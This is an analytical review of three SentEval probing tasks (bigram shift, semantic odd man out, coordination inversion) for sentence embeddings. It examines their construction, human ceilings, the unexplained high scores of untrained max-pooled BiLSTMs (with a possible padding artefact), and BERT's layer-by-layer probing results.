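Each word occurs naturally 80 times in the altered sentences instead of 100, because the program sometimes replaces it. In training, "spoonful" occurs more often in altered sentences, so the classifier treats it as evidence of alteration. In the test set, the program never inserts "spoonful", so the word occurs more often in intact sentences. With "onion", the classifier learns to expect an intact sentence, but many of the word's occurrences in the test set are insertions. With enough such words, the classifier's accuracy falls below 50%.

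The explanation assumes that the ban applied to the inserted word itself, not just to the pair of old and new words. If "spoonful" could replace "ploy" in training and "story" in the test, what the classifier learned would often still be correct. The below-chance score is some evidence that the ban applied to the inserted word.

A probe on sentence embeddings might also learn these misleading associations and score lower if the embeddings preserve the identity of each word well. The effect does not seem large, since the averaged vectors preserve word identity well enough to reach 91.6 per cent on the word-content task but do not fall below chance on SOMO. The probe probably cannot learn a separate association for each of thousands of words as easily as the word-count classifier does.

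The human ceiling is 81.2 per cent mostly because some replacements happen to make sense. In "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", "onion" replaced "cork". Conneau and colleagues wrote that the altered version is arguably no more anomalous than the original. In another sentence, someone says they did not come "to reunite you", where "reunite" replaced "undermine". People reasonably judged that sentence to be intact, but this counts as an error.

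Conneau and colleagues reported that people rated 62 per cent of the sentences as intact, while only 48 per cent were. If these figures cover the same 1,000 sentences as the 81.2 per cent ceiling, we can estimate how often people missed an alteration. Let m be the percentage of all sentences that were altered but rated intact, and f the percentage that were intact but rated altered. The total error is m + f = 100 − 81.2 = 18.8, and the excess of "intact" ratings is m − f = 62 − 48 = 14, so m = 16.4 and f = 2.4. People therefore accepted nearly a third of the altered sentences (16.4 / 52) but wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of the intact ones (2.4 / 48).

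With so few judgments per sentence, some of these errors are surely due to inattention. But inattention alone is hard to accept as the explanation for the imbalance, because it should have affected intact sentences too, and a large share of the altered sentences are good sentences.

Even an untrained BiLSTM with max pooling scores 73.3 per cent on this task, so a high score need not come from anything the encoder learned in training. A good score can show at most that the embedding preserves some information about whether a noun or verb fits the rest of its sentence, beyond the frequencies of the two word pairs it forms with its neighbours. That would be a substantial finding, but the information could come from word associations, grammatical cues or a representation of what the sentence means.

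### Coordination inversion

Coordinate clauses are clauses of equal rank joined by a connective such as "and" or "but". The program selects sentences made of two such clauses, and in half of them it swaps the clauses and leaves the connective in the middle. One of the original sentences is "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". Its altered version opens with the clause about feeling and ends with the clause about memories, with "but" still between them. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* finds the parts through grammatical annotation, in which one label links the two main clauses and another marks the connective. It then swaps the clauses with a probability of one half.

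Both clauses remain grammatical, so the probe needs some information about how people normally order what they say. The clues in the "memories" example are subtle. "Each one" normally refers to something already mentioned, but in the altered version "memories" comes afterwards. The emphasis also changes because the doubt, originally conceded at the start, now comes last, after the insistence that the feeling is real. But a novelist could have written either version, especially if an earlier sentence had mentioned the memories.

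Time and cause give clearer evidence of whether the clauses have been swapped. Mohebbi and colleagues use the example "the glass broke and i cut myself". Readers usually assume that events joined by "and" happened in the order given, so the reversed sentence, "i cut myself and the glass broke", suggests a different and less likely accident. A probe could use this cue if the embedding preserved the two events, their order, and something about which tends to lead to the other. But sometimes a single word is enough, because if a sentence contains "and then", the clause beginning with "then" is probably in its original place.

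With "but", the second clause often goes against an expectation raised by the first. "He knocked, but no one answered" works because people expect an answer after a knock. "No one answered, but he knocked" is odd because nobody can answer before the knock. Here too, a probe could learn a simpler pattern without any information about knocking and answering, since writers may use negative words more often after "but" than before it.

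Pronouns are another cue, since they usually follow the name they refer to. If the program reverses "Lisa picked up her coat, and she left", the result is "She left, and Lisa picked up her coat", which most people would take to be about two women. Interpreting the pronoun correctly depends on discourse, but a rule that ignores meaning would do nearly as well here. It would label a sentence "altered" if the subject of the first clause is a pronoun and the subject of the second is a name.

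Many sentences joined by "and" offer none of these cues. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* gives the example "I returned to my work, and Lisa headed for her office". Neither event causes the other. The only pronoun that depends on a name, "her", is in the same clause as "Lisa" and moves with it. "Lisa headed for her office, and I returned to my work" is just as good, so neither version gives any real evidence of whether the program swapped the clauses. Mohebbi and colleagues counted 9,883 test sentences out of 10,000 with "and" or "but" as the connective. The task's difficulty therefore depends heavily on how many of the "and" sentences work equally well in either order, which nobody seems to have counted.

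Conneau and colleagues removed one simple cue by balancing the sentences for clause length. Suppose writers tended to put the shorter clause first, with six words before the connective and nine after it. Reversing the clauses would put nine words before the connective, so a probe could do well just by estimating the connective's position. Balancing prevents this, but it does not remove cues from pronouns, negation or words such as "then".

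Capital letters and punctuation could also reveal an inversion. In the "memories" example, the program correctly changed "They" to "they" when it moved the clause, but a mechanical rule like this might wrongly lowercase names. A question mark that belonged to the second clause would end up after the other clause. The capitals are not essential, though, since Mohebbi and colleagues used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, and their probe still reached 76 per cent at its best layer.

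The word-pair classifier scores 55.7 per cent. Swapping the clauses keeps every word pair inside them and creates new pairs only at their edges, such as "but they" instead of "but I". So a few of these new pairs reveal the inversion, but most do not.

Averaged vectors score 52.7 per cent on this task with a linear probe and 54.8 with a multi-layer one, which is puzzling. Apart from capitals, both orders contain the same words, so their averages should match and the score should be close to 50, as it is for bigram shift. Conneau and colleagues described the averages as performing randomly on this task, but on 10,000 sentences, 54.8 is almost ten standard errors above chance.

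The words in the two halves of the dataset must therefore differ slightly. One conjecture is that the capitals differ, which would matter if the vectors distinguish "They" from "they". Another is that matching the clause lengths required selecting somewhat different kinds of sentence for each half, since no sentence appears in both versions. Whatever the cause, a score in the mid-fifties is not evidence that an embedding preserves the order of the clauses.

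Mohebbi and colleagues also examined how an inversion affects BERT's word vectors. They restored the original clause order in the altered test sentences and compared each word's vector in the two versions. The vectors of "and" and "but" changed considerably, while the others hardly changed. These connectives were also among the words that contributed most to the probe's decision. The researchers concluded that BERT encodes the oddity of the inverted order in the connective's vector.

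There is a simpler explanation for part of this result. Words inside a clause keep their neighbours when the clause moves, but the connective gets a new neighbour on each side. Its vector should therefore change in any encoder that uses context, even if the new order is as natural as the old one. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the vector changes less in symmetrical sentences, such as the one about Lisa's office. The contributions to the probe's decision are better evidence, though they were less stable than for bigram shift, with an average correlation of 0.63 when the probe was trained on a tenth of the data.

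*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) gives a further reason for caution. It compared language models pre-trained on normal text with others pre-trained on text in randomised word order. The model with normal training beat the randomised ones on only one of the suite's five semantic tasks, which include SOMO and CoordInv. So on at least one of those two, a model without any training on normal word order did just as well. The paper concluded that information about which words occur together is enough for reasonably high accuracy even on probing tasks that are sensitive to syntax.

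Probe accuracy near the human ceiling of 85.0 per cent shows that the embedding preserves something about which clause came first and some features that make one order more usual than the other. Those features may include causes and contrasts, but may also be as simple as the position of a name. "Discourse understanding" is too strong a description unless the probe also succeeds on sentences where such simple cues give the wrong answer.

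### Labels that record an edit

The codes in the released data mark whether the program altered each sentence. The loading script on Hugging Face uses I and O for bigram shift and coordination inversion, and C and O for semantic odd man out. Shatte, Kasthuriarachchy and Chetty (2021), who published a version of the tasks for tweets, define O as unmodified and C as modified. In their presentation, however, Conneau and colleagues described the question behind semantic odd man out as whether one can identify well-formed sentences. That is a different question, because the label depends on where a sentence came from and well-formedness does not.

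The altered "memories" sentence, "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories", has the label I, but it would have the label O if a novelist had written it that way. So no rule can give the correct label for every possible sentence. The best anyone can do is estimate p, the probability that the program altered a given sentence, and answer "altered" if p is more than one half. The expected accuracy on sentences with that probability is the larger of p and 1 − p. For a perfectly symmetrical "and" sentence, p is close to one half, so even an ideal reader would be right only about half the time.

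*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* overlooks this distinction when it describes half of the sentences in bigram shift and SOMO as non-fluent. That is nearly true of bigram shift, where at most a few per cent of the altered sentences read well, but people accepted nearly a third of the altered sentences in SOMO.

CoLA, a dataset of sentences that experts judged for acceptability, is much closer to a direct test of well-formedness than the altered-sentence tasks are. *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (2021) uses it alongside all three to study transfer between kinds of anomaly. Expert judgments can be wrong or disputed, but they are judgments of the sentence itself. The altered-sentence labels are easy to produce and avoid such disputes, but they penalise a probe that correctly finds nothing wrong with an altered sentence such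 as "The man knew he was there".

This also affects how to interpret scores above the human ceiling. People judge whether a sentence sounds right, whereas a probe trains on 100,000 examples of one program's edits and can learn any regularity in them. In SOMO, for instance, inserted words might be rarer on average than the words they replace, since the matching controls the frequency of word pairs but not of single words. A probe could use that difference to detect that "onion" has replaced "cork", even though the sentence with "onion" is good English.

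## The first results, and the puzzle of untrained encoders, 2018 to 2019

Conneau and colleagues first used the suite to compare three encoders. Two were BiLSTMs with two layers of 512 units, one with last-token pooling and one with max pooling. The third was a gated convolutional network with eight layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the previous vectors at that position and its two neighbours, so a vector in the last layer can depend on 17 consecutive words. Max pooling then combines the last layer's vectors into a sentence embedding. All three encoders used the same pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

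The researchers trained a separate copy of each encoder on each of seven tasks and left an eighth copy untrained. Three of the tasks were translating English into French, German and Finnish, using about two million sentences from European Parliament proceedings. The autoencoder and parsing copies used the English sentences from the same source, with the parse trees written as strings of brackets and labels. The SkipThought copies used 30 million sentences of fiction, and the entailment copies used about a million sentence pairs.

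The table gives the accuracy of half of these combinations on the altered-sentence tasks.

| Encoder | Training | Bigram shift (%) | Semantic odd man out (%) | Coordination inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, last token | None | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.3 |
| | French translation | 62.3 | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| | Parsing | 78.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| | Entailment | 54.5 | 53.3 | 66.5 |
| BiLSTM, max | None | 70.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
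| | French translation | 73.7 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| | Parsing | 82.1 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
| | Entailment | 65.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, max | None | 62.0 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| | French translation | 67.9 | 66.1 | 72.0 |
| | Parsing | 83.6 | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| | Entailment | 70.7 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

Pooling made the largest difference, above all on semantic odd man out. With last-token pooling, no copy of the BiLSTM scored above 55.6 per cent on that task, whereas most copies with max pooling scored about 73. Yet the two versions translated about equally well. In French translation, the last-token version scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, and the max-pooling version scored 27.0, but their accuracy on semantic odd man out was 52.0 and 73.2 per cent respectively. A decoder can therefore translate just as well from embeddings that do not let the probe solve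 the task.

The training task mattered more for bigram shift and coordination inversion. Parsing gave the best results on bigram shift, which makes sense because the parse tree lists the grammatical category of every word in order. Translation gave the best results on coordination inversion, up to 76.2 per cent for the max-pooled BiLSTM trained to translate into German. Entailment training had opposite effects on the two max-pooled encoders, leaving the BiLSTM below its untrained copy on all three tasks but raising the convolutional network's score on each. It is therefore risky to conclude from one architecture that a training task teaches or erases a property.

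### High scores without training

An untrained encoder still receives pretrained word vectors, so its embeddings can preserve much of the information in those vectors, along with some information about word order. Comparing the untrained encoder with averaged word vectors shows what the architecture contributes, and comparing it with the trained encoder shows what training adds.

On coordination inversion, averaged vectors score 54.8 per cent, an untrained max-pooled BiLSTM scores 68.3, and the same encoder trained on French scores 75.4, so training accounts for 7 of the 21 points gained over averaged vectors. On bigram shift, training accounts for 3 of the 23 points gained. On semantic odd man out, averaged vectors score 54.2, the untrained encoder 73.3 and the trained one 73.2, so training adds nothing.

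The results on bigram shift and coordination inversion are fairly easy to explain. Even an untrained BiLSTM is sensitive to word order, and the probe can learn what an altered order looks like from 100,000 labelled examples. But Conneau and colleagues pointed out that information about position should not help with semantic odd man out, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. To detect the replacement, the probe needs some information about how well a word fits its context, which an encoder with random weights has not learned.

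The scores on this task are also oddly uniform. Ten of the sixteen max-pooled encoders, including the untrained BiLSTM, score between 73.2 and 73.6 per cent, a smaller spread than one would expect from chance alone on 10,000 sentences. The same encoders differ greatly on other measures, such as word content, where the max-pooled BiLSTM scores 88.8 per cent without training and 10.3 after training on parsing. If the task measured how much an encoder represents about meaning, such different encoders would be unlikely to score so alike. The pattern looks more like the effect of a single cue that is available in all of them and reveals the label of a fixed share of the sentences.

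Conneau and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. For the translation and SkipThought encoders, the semantic odd man out score stayed mostly flat from the first pass through the training data, while translation quality kept improving. They concluded that whatever the max-pooled BiLSTM captures about the task is already present in its architecture.

A comparison with people makes that harder to accept. People accepted too many sentences, rating 62 per cent as intact, whereas the probe on the untrained encoder called 83 per cent altered when only 52 per cent were. Conneau and colleagues saw no clear reason why it rejected so many good original sentences.

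The 83 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 73.3 per cent. If 52 of every 100 sentences were altered and the probe labelled 83 as altered, at least 31 of those 83 were intact, so it classified at most 69 of the 100 correctly. Conneau and colleagues called the comparison preliminary, and the sample or the embeddings may have differed from those in the main experiment.

They guessed that "other architectural biases are at work", meaning that the network's design favours useful sentence embeddings even before training. They cited similar observations about untrained image networks and left the explanation to later research. The obvious alternative is that an unnoticed cue reveals the label without any information about meaning.

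An earlier analysis of max pooling gives the architectural explanation little support. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) counted how many of the maximum values came from each word's state in a few example sentences. In an untrained BiLSTM, the maxima were spread fairly evenly over the sentence, with somewhat more from the first and last states. This spread would help an embedding preserve most of the words, but it gives no special weight to a word that does not belong.

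### How much a probe can memorise

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a more general reason why untrained encoders do well in probing experiments. Their probe used an LSTM's state at one word to predict the word's part of speech or its supertag, a more detailed label that also specifies which phrases the word can combine with. They did not use the altered-sentence tasks.

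With all the probe's training data, drawn from about 50,000 sentences, the untrained LSTM reached 93.8 per cent on parts of speech and 85.4 on supertags. The best trained models, which were language models, reached 97.0 and 93.1. With only 1 per cent of the data, the untrained LSTM's first layer fell to 74.5 and 62.0 per cent, while the best language model still reached 94.8 and 83.9. Giving each word its most frequent tag would have scored 81.8 and 62.3.

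Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which tag goes with which combination of words, which it could do with enough examples if the state at each word preserved the identity of its neighbours. They tested this by training probes to recover the neighbouring words themselves, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. Much of the untrained LSTM's high tagging score therefore came from the probe memorising its training data, whereas the trained models had learned something closer to the grammatical categories.

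Memorised word combinations could also explain much of an untrained encoder's score on bigram shift, where an odd pair of neighbouring words often reveals the swap. They are a poor explanation for its score on semantic odd man out, because Conneau and colleagues matched the frequencies of the original and altered word pairs and used different replacement words in the training and test sets. Training the probe on 1,000 sentences instead of 100,000 would be an easy way to test this explanation on all three tasks.

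### Other researchers get about 50

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) investigated how much trained encoders gain over random ones. They built three random encoders, each producing embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The first multiplied every word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, which discards word order. The second was an untrained BiLSTM. The third was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

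On ten downstream tasks, the gains from training were small. InferSent, a max-pooled BiLSTM trained on entailment, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, although its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage. Wieting and Kiela concluded that much of the power of sentence embeddings comes from the pretrained word vectors.

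They also ran the probing tasks. The table compares their results with the 2018 results and with those in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, which tested eleven published encoders but no untrained one.

| Encoder | Source | Bigram shift (%) | Semantic odd man out (%) | Coordination inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM, max | Conneau and colleagues | 70.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
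| Untrained BiLSTM, max | Wieting and Kiela | 55.2 | 49.7 | 63.1 |
| Echo state network | Wieting and Kiela | 62.9 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Random projection | Wieting and Kiela | 49.8 | 49.5 | 54.1 |
| Entailment BiLSTM, max | Conneau and colleagues | 65.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| InferSent | Wieting and Kiela | 57.3 | 53.0 | 65.8 |
| InferSent | *Evaluation of sentence embeddings* | 56.6 | 55.8 | 68.3 |
| SkipThought BiLSTM, max | Conneau and colleagues | 73.8 | 73.6 | 71.0 |
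| SkipThought BiLSTM, last token | Conneau and colleagues | 60.1 | 55.6 | 67.7 |
| SkipThought | Wieting and Kiela | 69.4 | 54.5 | 68.9 |
| SkipThought | *Evaluation of sentence embeddings* | 70.2 | 54.7 | 71.9 |

Wieting and Kiela's untrained BiLSTM scored 49.7 per cent on semantic odd man out, no better than guessing and almost 24 points below the 2018 figure. Training helped only a little, and no encoder in either later study came near 73. The highest score, 59.2 per cent, came from averaging the word vectors of ELMo, a pair of language models that read the sentence in opposite directions. ELMo was not a weak model, since it also reached 85.2 per cent on bigram shift, higher than any 2018 encoder. Even BERT later scored below 73 on semantic odd man out.

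Other results agree much better across the three studies. The original SkipThought, which uses the encoder's final state as its embedding, scores 54.5 and 54.7 per cent on semantic odd man out, close to the 55.6 per cent of the 2018 copy with last-token pooling. On coordination inversion, the untrained BiLSTMs' scores differ by only about 5 points. The disagreement is largest for semantic odd man out and involves only the max-pooled encoders of 2018, whose bigram-shift scores also look high.

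By elimination, the difference in scores seems to come from how the embeddings were computed. The choice of probe does not explain it, because the untrained BiLSTM of 2018 still scored 73.0 with logistic regression, which Wieting and Kiela also used. A cue in the wording of the sentences is also unlikely, because the later studies used the same dataset and their probes should have detected it too. If max-pooled BiLSTMs were inherently good at this task, Wieting and Kiela's encoder should have scored well too. Their word vectors and random weights did differ, but most of the trained encoders of 2018 also score about 73, so an unusually lucky set of random weights cannot be the whole explanation.

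### Padding as a possible cause

Encoders process sentences in batches, and every sentence in a batch must have the same number of positions, so software pads the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes this padding, the zeros can change the embedding. For example, if a sentence's three word vectors have the values −0.5, −0.2 and −0.4 in one dimension, the maximum is −0.2 without padding and 0 with it. Many such zeros in an embedding show that the sentence was shorter than others in its batch.

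Wieting and Kiela found that padding had inflated some published results. The original InferSent included the padding zeros when pooling. It scored 81.6 per cent on classifying film reviews as positive or negative when sentences were sorted by length before batching, and 79.9 per cent when they were unsorted. Padding had changed the embeddings of 23 per cent of the review sentences, and 91 per cent of those were positive, so the classifier could use the zeros as a clue to the answer.

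The toolkit's code shows how padding and labels can become linked. In the copy of SentEval that Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022) released with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*, the program sorts a probing task's sentences by length and then by label. In the altered-sentence tasks, this puts the altered sentences of each length before the intact ones. A batch of four might therefore contain the last two eight-word sentences, which are intact, and the first two nine-word sentences, which are altered. Only the shorter, intact sentences would need padding.

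Nobody seems to have tested whether this affected semantic odd man out, or published any other explanation of the 73 per cent, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the probe calls a sentence intact if its embedding shows padding and altered if it does not. In a balanced test set of 10,000, it gets all 5,000 altered sentences right, plus every intact sentence with padding. It needs 2,330 of these to reach 73.3 per cent. Sentences of 5 to 28 words give 23 points where the length changes. With the toolkit's default batch of 128, each point would leave about 64 intact sentences with padding, or some 1,470 in total, enough for 65 per cent accuracy. A larger batch could account for the rest.

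This would explain why very different encoders have almost the same score, and why encoders with last-token pooling, which need not be affected by padding, score near 50. It would also explain why the probe classified most sentences as altered, since it would assign that label whenever it detected no padding. A sentence's embedding would depend on its batch, so the sentences shown to people might have received different embeddings if the researchers encoded them separately. That could account for the mismatch between 83 and 73.3 per cent.

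The padding explanation has two difficulties. First, the max-pooled BiLSTM trained on entailment scored only 62.1 per cent, so padding would have to be less visible in its embeddings. Second, the training set is ten times larger but has the same 23 changes of length, so with batches of 128 only about 1.5 per cent of its sentences would carry the clue, and a probe may not learn it from so few. Conneau and colleagues do not say whether their pooling included the padding. Repeating the experiment with pooling restricted to the actual words would show whether padding explains the result.

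I would not use the 73 per cent result as evidence that an untrained BiLSTM encodes whether words fit together, or as a standard for judging later models. It is safer to compare them with the results of about 50 per cent for random encoders and 53 to 59 per cent for trained ones.

### Correlations with practical tasks

Conneau and colleagues also asked whether encoders that do well on the probing tasks do well on downstream tasks. They ranked more than 40 sets of embeddings by their score on each task and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

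Word content correlated positively with every downstream task, which suggested that knowing the words in a sentence was enough to do well on them. After word content, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion correlated positively with the most downstream tasks. Semantic odd man out, for example, correlated with the entailment task of SICK but not with its relatedness task, which involves rating how close two sentences are in meaning. Conneau and colleagues thought this made sense because entailment requires a deeper analysis. Sentence length correlated negatively with most downstream tasks.

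A correlation between encoders' scores on semantic odd man out and on downstream tasks does not show that the downstream classifiers use the information the probe measures, because the encoders differ in many ways at once. For example, changing an untrained BiLSTM from last-token to max pooling raises semantic odd man out from 51.1 to 73.3 per cent and SICK entailment from 71.6 to 80.8. This change alone produces a correlation, even if the entailment classifier does not use whatever the probe detected.

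The pattern is very different among the max-pooled BiLSTMs alone. The copy trained on entailment has the lowest score on semantic odd man out and the highest on SICK entailment, 84.5 per cent. SICK entailment is very similar to its training task, but the copy also has the highest score on six other downstream tasks, including classifying film and product reviews. If padding inflated the max-pooled results, it might have created further correlations, since Wieting and Kiela found the same problem in several of the downstream tasks.

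The 40 sets of embeddings are also not 40 independent observations. For instance, the three max-pooled BiLSTMs trained on translation differ by less than 2.5 points on every probing task, so together they provide little more information than one would. A significance test that counts them separately overstates the evidence.

A different selection of encoders can reverse the result. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) calculated the same kind of correlation from the published scores of the eleven encoders in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. Word content had the weakest average correlation with the downstream tasks, 0.04, and sentence length had the strongest, 0.83. Merely comparing different encoders cannot have made the downstream classifiers rely on sentence length in one study and be hindered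 by it in the other.

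## Reading BERT layer by layer, before and after fine-tuning, 2019 to 2020

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token using attention, a weighted combination of information from all the tokens in the text. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words and to classify, from the vector of a marker placed before the text, whether two sentences were consecutive. Each layer's vectors provide a sentence embedding, so researchers could test at which layer a property becomes decodable.

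Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran all ten SentEval tasks on each layer of BERT. They used the base version, which has twelve layers with vectors of 768 numbers and converts all text to lower case. They used first-token pooling, which takes the vector of the opening marker as the sentence embedding. Mohebbi and colleagues later repeated several of the tasks on the same model with mean pooling. The table gives both sets of results for the altered-sentence tasks.

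| Layer | Bigram shift, first token (%) | Bigram shift, mean (%) | Coordination inversion, first token (%) | Coordination inversion, mean (%) | Semantic odd man out, first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 57 | 53.9 | 55 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 72 | 58.5 | 57 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 84 | 59.3 | 60 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 74.4 | 87 | 58.1 | 62 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 81.4 | 88 | 64.1 | 66 | 60.2 |
| 6 | 82.9 | 90 | 71.1 | 71 | 60.7 |
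| 7 | 83.0 | 91 | 74.8 | 74 | 61.6 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 91 | 76.4 | 75 | 62.1 |
| 9 | 87.0 | 91 | 78.7 | 76 | 63.4 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 91 | 78.4 | 74 | 63.3 |
| 11 | 86.8 | 90 | 77.6 | 73 | 64.4 |
| 12 | 86.4 | 89 | 74.9 | 72 | 65.2 |

With first-token pooling, BERT beat all the encoders of 2018 on bigram shift and coordination inversion. It came within about 6 points of the human ceiling on coordination inversion and 11 on bigram shift. On semantic odd man out it fell 16 points short. Its best layer scored 8 points below the 73.3 per cent reported for the untrained BiLSTM of 2018, but later researchers could not reproduce that figure. ELMo's 59.2 per cent is a safer comparison, and BERT beat it by 6 points.

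Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained BERT. It scored between 49 and 51 per cent on these three tasks at every layer, so all of BERT's success on them depends on training. But this baseline is much weaker than the untrained BiLSTM, which started from pretrained word vectors. The untrained BERT's word vectors were random, and it did no better than guessing on word content. The gap between the trained and untrained versions therefore includes everything BERT learned, about both the uses of single words and the structure of sentences.

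The pooling rule changes the shape of the curves as well as their height. At layer 3, the bigram shift probe scores 65 per cent on the first token and 84 per cent on the mean. The word vectors at that layer already clearly encode the swap, but the information takes several more layers to reach the first token. A first-token curve shows when information reaches that token, which may be well after the network has computed it.

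On coordination inversion, by contrast, the mean has at most a small advantage in the lower layers and falls slightly behind from layer 8. A plausible reason is that the connective's vector holds most of the evidence of an inversion. Averaging dilutes that vector among all the others, whereas attention can give it extra weight.

### Surface, syntax and semantics

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes a hierarchy, with surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their results support only part of this claim, which became very popular. The table shows which layer scores highest on each task with first-token pooling, and which others come within one point.

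| Task | Group | Peak layer | Score at peak (%) | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5–6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
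| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |
| Semantic odd man out | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |

Accuracy on the surface tasks peaks early. On sentence length it then falls to 69.5 per cent at layer 12, while the untrained BERT stays near 91 per cent. Jawahar and colleagues suggested that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of these basic features.

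Syntax and semantics are much harder to tell apart by layer. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do all the semantic tasks except semantic odd man out. The peak for tense means little, since the scores from layer 6 to layer 11 differ by only 0.3 points.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim on these figures using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when the order of the groups and the order of the peaks are unrelated. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks but fell to 0.269 without the surface tasks. It fell because, in the 15 possible pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in only 8, earlier in 3, and at the same layer in 4.

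The result also depends on which tasks are labeled syntactic and which semantic. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that tense and number arguably belong to grammar, and Conneau and colleagues had already called the boundary somewhat arbitrary. If we move the tense, subject number and object number tasks to the syntactic group, the results fit the hierarchy much better. The two remaining semantic tasks, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion, then peak later than the syntactic tasks in 10 of 12 pairs and tie in the other two.

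However, the results fit equally well if the tasks are grouped by whether their sentences were altered, rather than by syntax and semantics. The three altered-sentence tasks peak later than the five tasks with parser labels in 13 of 15 pairs and tie in the other two. Eight tasks are too few to tell whether the upper layers are better at representing meaning or at anything that requires checking whether the parts of a sentence fit together, including the order of two neighbouring words.

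A property can also be located by the layer at which its score first covers half the distance from 50 per cent to its maximum. Bigram shift and semantic odd man out both reach this point at layer 4, although their peaks are three layers apart and the suite assigns them to different groups. Coordination inversion reaches it at layer 6. By this measure, semantic odd man out, which supposedly shows that semantics is encoded in the top layers, appears no later than bigram shift, a syntactic task.

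The other experiments of Jawahar and colleagues also found syntactic information across much of the network. They grouped the vectors of short phrases into ten clusters and compared the clusters with phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and about half as good at layer 12. In another test, they hid a verb and trained a probe to predict from the vector at its position whether the verb was singular or plural. The best results came from layer 8 or 9, depending on how many nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. Subject number, a semantic task in the suite, peaks at layer 6.

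Their last experiment gives more support to the idea that BERT's middle layers encode syntax. They approximated BERT's vectors by combining word vectors with codes for each word's place in the sentence. Codes based on a parse tree gave a closer approximation than codes based on left-to-right position from layer 5 upwards, but not in the first four layers. The experiment compared only a few coding schemes, so the result does not show that BERT builds a parse tree.

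Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) provided independent support for the hierarchy in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They probed the vectors of words and phrases instead of sentence embeddings. They gave a probe access to all layers up to a certain depth and measured how much each further layer improved the probe's performance. They found the steps of traditional language software in the expected order: parts of speech, parsing, the recognition of names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

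Niu and colleagues found that the average layer calculated from these improvements follows the expected order closely, with a correlation of 0.93. But on every task the largest single improvement came within the first four layers. Semantic tasks have later averages mainly because their small improvements are spread across the whole network, so the average does not identify a place where BERT handles semantics.

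Niu and colleagues also built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer and each token, and trained it from 20 random starting points per task. The correlation between the preferred layer and the three task groups was 0.503 with the surface tasks included and 0.134 without them. For bigram shift, the preferred layer varied considerably between sentences and between random starts. The preferred tokens were much more stable. They were the two swapped words in bigram shift, the replaced word in semantic odd man out, and the connective in coordination inversion. This agrees with what Mohebbi and colleagues found for the two tasks they examined, and suggests that it is more useful to ask which token carries the information than which layer does.

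A weaker form of the hierarchy still has support. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it an emerging consensus for large language models and partially confirms it. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a similar pattern, found without training probes, in several newer models. According to *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), errors of grammar and word form typically register in earlier layers than errors of meaning. The 2019 scores are compatible with such a tendency but not with three separate zones.

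### Fine-tuning changes the scores

In 2019, people usually fine-tuned BERT, adding a small classifier to the pretrained model and training all the weights together on a practical task. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* used the three altered-sentence tasks to test whether fine-tuning adds or removes linguistic knowledge.

The researchers compared three twelve-layer models. The first was BERT, this time in a version that distinguishes capital letters. RoBERTa has nearly the same design, but its developers trained it for longer, on more text, and without the task of judging whether sentences are consecutive. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. The researchers used linear probes and tried both first-token and mean pooling.

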